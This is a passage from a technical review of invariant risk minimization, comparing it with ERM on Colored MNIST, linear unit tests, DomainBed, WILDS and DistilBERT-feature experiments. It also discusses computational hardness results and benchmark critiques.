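Most earlier experiments on Colored MNIST followed the original paper and used all 50,000 images for each update. Zhang and colleagues found that minibatches of about 1,000 improved all seven earlier methods, raising their mean accuracy from 67.0% to 68.4% and almost eliminating the differences between them. A version of IRMv1 that penalizes the gradient with respect to all the classifier's weights had been the weakest with full batches, at 65.4%, but reached 68.4% with minibatches. Part of the apparent progress from one IRM method to the next may therefore have come from how well each worked with full batches.

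They attribute the improvement to the randomness of small batches, which can help an optimizer leave poor local minima. Results from three techniques designed to improve large-batch training only partly supported this explanation. The best of them, which also penalizes solutions whose loss rises sharply nearby, raised the mean to 67.6%.

However, the comparison was not entirely even. The researchers kept the original settings for full batches but tuned the penalty weight, learning rate and length of pretraining for small batches. Small-batch training also made about 9,800 updates in 200 epochs, whereas full-batch training made 500 updates in 500 epochs.

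Small batches also made the methods less sensitive to color. The game's gap between test environments, for example, fell from 8.8 to 1.7 points.

Nearly all the methods became less accurate when the hidden layers had more than the usual 390 units, which fits the earlier point that large networks can make the penalty vanish by memorizing labels. In a separate experiment, where classes, digits or shades of color were unevenly distributed across environments, BLOC-IRM's average accuracy ranged from 66.3% to 67.3%, and IRMv1's from 64.9% to 66.1%.

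### How hard the exact problem is

All these methods can end in a poor solution, and for one version of the problem a fundamental reason is computational hardness. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether two environments share a non-trivial invariant solution, even when all the relations are linear. A polynomial-time algorithm for this decision would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, including 3SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a given logical formula. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

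Choosing the variables is difficult because d variables have 2ᵈ subsets. For any one subset, two least-squares fits are enough to check whether the coefficients agree. The paper also shows that, if P ≠ NP, the error of any computationally efficient estimator can shrink arbitrarily slowly as data accumulate. This worst-case result is compatible with the good results of Gu and colleagues on 70 variables, because randomly generated systems need not be among the hard ones.

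The theorem also does not apply directly to IRM with a free linear representation. With two environments and many inputs, the ellipsoids of scalar invariance usually share many points, so finding a solution is easy. However, most of these solutions use spurious features.

The same paper proposes an estimator that makes variable selection tractable under additional assumptions. It minimizes the worst-case risk over a set of possible changes, allowing larger changes in directions that look spurious. One parameter moves the solution smoothly from the most predictive model to the causal one.

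Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, assume instead that environments differ by shifts added to the inputs and that the label's noise has the same variance everywhere. Their method, NegDRO, extends worst-environment training by allowing negative weights on some environments. With N environments and a limit of −γ on each weight, it minimizes

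worst risk + γN·(worst risk − average risk)

A large γ forces the risks to be equal. The objective is not convex, but under the paper's conditions every stationary point is a global optimum and equals the causal model, so gradient descent finds it in polynomial time. Two environments can be enough, regardless of the number of inputs. By comparison, two methods that search all subsets took over half an hour with 25 inputs.

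NegDRO depends on its assumption about the noise. In the NegDRO paper's three-variable example, the label noise is constant and the noise in the two inputs varies, so the only linear predictor with equal risks is X₁, the cause. In the regression of Arjovsky and colleagues, the label noise varies and the noise in X₂ is constant, so the only linear predictor with equal risks is X₂ with a coefficient of 1. NegDRO with a large γ would therefore select the spurious input.

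## Results on wider benchmarks

Colored MNIST favors IRMv1 because it has a single spurious feature whose relation to the label reverses at test time. Most broader comparisons have found little or no advantage for IRMv1 over ERM. Researchers disagree about whether this reflects a weakness of the method or of the tests.

### Linear unit tests

Aubin and colleagues designed six small linear problems to show which kinds of spurious feature an algorithm can reject. Two are the ten-input regression and the cow and camel classification described earlier. In the third, two classes differ slightly but consistently in five inputs, and differ by a large margin in five others, in a direction that is random and changes with the environment. The remaining three apply a fixed random rotation to the inputs of the first three. Every observed input then mixes stable and spurious features, so an algorithm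 can't succeed by selecting whole variables.

For each method, the researchers tried 20 random settings and kept the one with the lowest error on new data from the training environments. They then shuffled the spurious inputs and measured the error again. The table shows the results for the three environments of each unrotated problem.

| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (mean squared error) | 1.62, 14.25, 24.22 | 0.20, 11.98, 21.27 | 0.05, 11.27, 19.93 |
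| Cows and camels (% wrong) | 40, 47, 40 | 43, 50, 42 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Small stable margin (% wrong) | 48, 48, 47 | 49, 49, 48 | 0, 0, 0 |

The regression is the only problem that IRMv1 comes close to solving. It removes about 70% to 90% of ERM's excess error over the oracle on this problem, and rotating the inputs makes almost no difference.

On the cow and camel problem, IRMv1 appears to use only the background. Its error rates on the shuffled examples are 43%, 50% and 42%, exactly what a classifier using only the background would get. A classifier with large weights on the animal features would score better on the IRMv1 objective, with almost no risk and almost no penalty. Such weights are hard to reach because the animal features are so small in scale. The Adam optimizer moves all weights at roughly similar speeds, so the classifier learns to use the background much sooner. The penalty does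 little to correct this, because the background is almost equally reliable in all three environments. A classifier that predicts from the background with 97% confidence has a summed penalty of only about 0.01.

IRMv1 fails on the third problem for a different reason. With three environments and five spurious inputs, some weighted sum of the spurious inputs separates the classes equally well in all three environments, so it satisfies even the exact IRM constraint. When Aubin and colleagues added environments, IRMv1 approached the best possible error at about six environments, one more than the number of spurious inputs, as the theory of Rosenfeld and colleagues predicts. On the cow and camel problem, IRMv1 still did worse than ERM when both were given up to ten environments.

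### DomainBed

Domain generalization is the task of training on several environments and predicting in a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared test suite for this task, because earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and tuning rules. For its first release in 2020, they compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets: Colored MNIST, rotated digits, VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. Each environment served in turn as the test environment. They tried 20 random settings of every algorithm per test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

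For each of three rules for choosing among the 20 settings, the table gives average accuracy over all seven datasets and accuracy on the reversed-color environment of Colored MNIST.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM, all datasets (%) | IRM, all datasets (%) | ERM, reversed colors (%) | IRM, reversed colors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
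| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Examples from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 30.0 | 65.2 |

Under the first rule, most of IRM's one-point deficit comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than a point under that rule. ERM outperformed the best previously published results on four datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network (ResNet-50), strong data augmentation and careful tuning.

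The reversed-color results confirm the earlier concern about tuning on test data. With some of the 20 random settings, IRM largely ignored color, but identifying those settings required labeled images with reversed colors. Without such images, a developer could expect a result closer to 10.1% than to 65.2%. IRM's small lead in the last row depends entirely on Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM 69.0%.

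DomainBed's average for Colored MNIST hides how much accuracy depended on the test environment. Under the first selection rule, ERM averaged 52.0% and IRM 51.8%, but both scored about 73% when the test environment was one of the two original training environments and 10% when it was the reversed one. In the first two cases, the reversed environment was part of the training data, so color matched the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled images. Color was therefore of little use to ERM in predicting the label, and these tests could not show any benefit from IRM.

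Holding out each training environment in turn favored networks that learned nothing here, although it seems closer to the real task. If color matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, a network trained on either one learns its color rule and fails on the other. A network that guesses gets 50% in both. The IRM constraint doesn't help because it has no effect when training on a single environment. This probably explains why both methods fell below 50% in the two easier tests.

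DomainBed has also drawn criticism for not isolating the test environment well enough. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the test environment is supposed to be unseen, but DomainBed's definition of the task does not address pretrained weights. A network that saw similar images in pretraining may do well on the test environment without having learned anything invariant from the training environments.

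### WILDS

For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with changes that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, cameras or users. They tuned every method on validation data that differed from the training data in a similar way to the test data. In the wildlife task, for example, the validation photographs came from cameras that appeared in neither the training nor the test set. Tuning this way gives IRM a better chance than DomainBed's first rule does, because a model that relies on the peculiarities of the training cameras should do worse on validation.

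IRM nevertheless scored below ERM on eight of the nine datasets where Koh and colleagues tested it. They did not test it on the tenth, a detection task, because the method does not carry over easily to detection. Higher numbers are better in every row.

| Task | Environments | Measure | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying wild animals | 323 cameras | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Detecting tumors | 5 hospitals | Accuracy (%) | 70.3 | 64.2 |
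| Identifying genetic changes in cells | 51 experimental batches | Accuracy (%) | 29.9 | 8.2 |
| Predicting the activity of molecules | 120,084 molecular scaffolds | Average precision (%) | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 16 demographic groups | Worst-group accuracy (%) | 56.0 | 66.3 |
| Classifying land use | Years and world regions | Worst-region accuracy (%) | 32.3 | 30.0 |
| Estimating wealth from satellite images | Countries, urban or rural | Worst correlation | 0.45 | 0.43 |
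| Judging the sentiment of reviews | 2,586 users | 10th-percentile accuracy (%) | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Completing program code | 8,421 code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names (%) | 67.9 | 64.3 |

The differences for tumors and wealth are within the variation between runs, but several of the others are far larger than that. The one improvement was on toxic comments. Koh and colleagues attribute it to their implementation, which showed the model more examples from the minority groups, so it is not clear evidence for IRM. Worst-group training did better still on that task, at 70.0%.

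Having few examples per environment may explain some of the losses. The molecule dataset averages fewer than four molecules per scaffold, so a single scaffold's estimate of the IRMv1 derivative is mostly noise. But the cell images come from batches of about 2,500 each, and IRM still lost nearly three quarters of ERM's accuracy on them.

The DomainBed and WILDS results also support different ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better test results using validation data that resembled the training environments. Koh and colleagues got equal or better results using validation data that differed from the training environments, possibly because WILDS has many more environments. In a WILDS dataset with hundreds of cameras, a few held-out cameras are a reasonable sample of future ones. DomainBed datasets often have only four environments, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons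 and sketches, and performance on one may be a poor predictor of performance on another.

### Problems with the penalty and its optimization

One explanation for these results is that the IRMv1 penalty is a poor substitute for the exact constraint. Its known flaws include the zero-penalty solutions that Kamath and colleagues found. In *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) report that small changes to the optimal regressor in linear problems can make IRMv1 unstable. It can then generalize worse than ERM, which converges to the minimum for the pooled data. Such instability would matter a great deal on natural data, where no relation is likely to be exactly the same in every hospital or country. Xiao and Madhyastha also describe problems with scaling.

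Another explanation is that the objective is adequate but training fails to minimize it. In the cow and camel problem, for example, a classifier with almost no risk and no penalty exists, but IRMv1 doesn't find it. Better optimization would not necessarily give IRMv1 an advantage over ERM, however, since the richer features of Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou helped ERM just as much on the tumor task.

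A single test accuracy cannot separate these causes, so *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes splitting a model's error into components. This would be more useful to a developer than another ranking, because a missing feature and a classifier that uses the wrong feature need different remedies.

### Do the benchmarks reward invariance?

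Even a perfect implementation of IRM might not beat ERM on most of these datasets, because the two methods have the same exact solution when the best prediction from the full input is the same in every environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that this condition probably holds for all their datasets except Colored MNIST. For example, a sketch and a photograph of a dog look different, but both are labeled "dog". A network mainly needs to recognize dogs in an unfamiliar style, and rejecting unstable features may not help much with that.

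The WILDS datasets cause large drops in accuracy. In the tumor task, ERM scored 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from the test hospital. But a drop doesn't prove that the model used a spurious feature. The test hospital's images may look different enough to make the relevant features harder to recognize.

Comparing many models on the same pair of datasets also provides evidence about the benchmarks. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues credit Miller and others with discovering "accuracy on the line", a nearly linear relation in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on shifted data too. One would expect the opposite if the models gained their accuracy from features that fail at test time.

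Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern shows that the benchmarks are flawed. They derive conditions under which a change of environment can expose reliance on spurious features, and conclude that a strong positive relation should not appear when those conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks show such a relation, so they argue that these benchmarks cannot measure the benefit of removing spurious features. The datasets they examined came from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

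Colored MNIST shows why a benchmark needs a large change in the spurious correlation. The color rule is 85% accurate in training and the shape rule 75%. If color matches the label 78% of the time in a new environment, the correlation has weakened considerably, but the color rule is still more accurate. The shape rule is more accurate only when that figure falls below 75%. On a benchmark with a milder change, a model that uses color would score higher, and the designers might conclude that spurious features do no harm.

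The argument is a strong reason not to treat DomainBed averages as conclusive evidence about IRM. It is weaker as a way to classify a dataset, because whether training and test accuracy rise together also depends on which models one compares. If the models all relied on color equally and differed only in how well they recognized digits, both accuracies would rise together even with reversed colors.

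A positive relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on a whole test set can also hide failures within that set. Suppose 85% of the test images have colors as in the first training environment and 15% have reversed colors. The color rule then scores 78% overall and the shape rule 75%, although the color rule is wrong on 90% of the reversed images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method to search standard test sets for groups where such failures occur. In some benchmarks, they found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on subsets containing more than half of the test examples. A search like this could pick out some examples by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation if the subsets are semantically coherent, as the researchers describe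 them.

Better tests are possible. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* lists the few existing datasets that meet its conditions and recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break an established correlation. But IRM may gain little even on a suitable test. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that removing spurious features is feasible when they are few and change strongly, as in Colored MNIST, and harder with the subtle, high-dimensional changes typical of DomainBed. On its own version of Colored MNIST, collecting more data helped far more than changing the method. IRM scored 72.0% and ERM 69.0% with 500 training examples, compared with 91.0% and 90.0% with 2,000.

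### Tests on pretrained language models

In the latest tests on text, IRM again does well when the environments clearly expose a known spurious feature. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* describes a 2021 study in which Dranker and others tested IRM on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in the frequency of a known bias.

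The paper's own experiments use DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with about 66 million parameters. The researchers kept the model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its 768 output features, using either ERM or IRMv1. They created spurious features in three ways:

- **Caused by the label:** they inserted a neutral word that usually matched the label, such as "moon" or "sun", throughout each text.
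- **Caused by a hidden variable:** the hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted feature.
- **Caused by selection:** they kept mostly examples in which some existing feature agreed with the label.

In each case, the strength of the correlation differed between two training environments, and the correlation reversed at test time.

| Source of the spurious feature | Helpfulness of book reviews, ERM / IRMv1 (%) | Topic of news articles, ERM / IRMv1 (%) | Genre of film plots, ERM / IRMv1 (%) |
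|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Hidden variable | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRMv1 did better in all nine comparisons, but it lost 2 to 12 points of accuracy on data like the training data. However, the researchers chose the penalty weight by accuracy in the reversed environment, which is the selection rule that made IRM look best in DomainBed. The four weights they tried, from 50 to 125, often gave similar results, so the exact choice within that range may not matter much, but a developer would still need a reason to use a weight in that range.

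The results for hidden variables are also less secure than they appear in the table. The tuning runs averaged over different correlation strengths. In those with a hidden variable, ERM beat IRMv1 on all three datasets, at every noise level and penalty weight, and led the best IRMv1 setting by 1 to 3 points. This contradicts the paper's statement that IRMv1 consistently outperformed ERM in the tuning runs, and suggests that IRMv1's advantage with hidden variables depends on how the environments are set up.

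A more realistic experiment used 397,000 short biographies to predict a person's profession. Gender is naturally associated with profession in these texts, and the researchers resampled them so that 99% of people in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test environment had the gender typical of their profession. They also changed a quarter of the labels at random. Over ten pairs of professions, IRMv1 raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gain was larger for similar professions, where ERM had fewer other clues. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

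Training only a linear classifier avoids some of the difficulties IRMv1 has with large networks. With 768 features and tens of thousands of examples in most experiments, the classifier has little capacity to memorize labels, and the pretrained model already supplies features other than the spurious one. Full fine-tuning, which the paper leaves to future work, would remove this limit on memorization.
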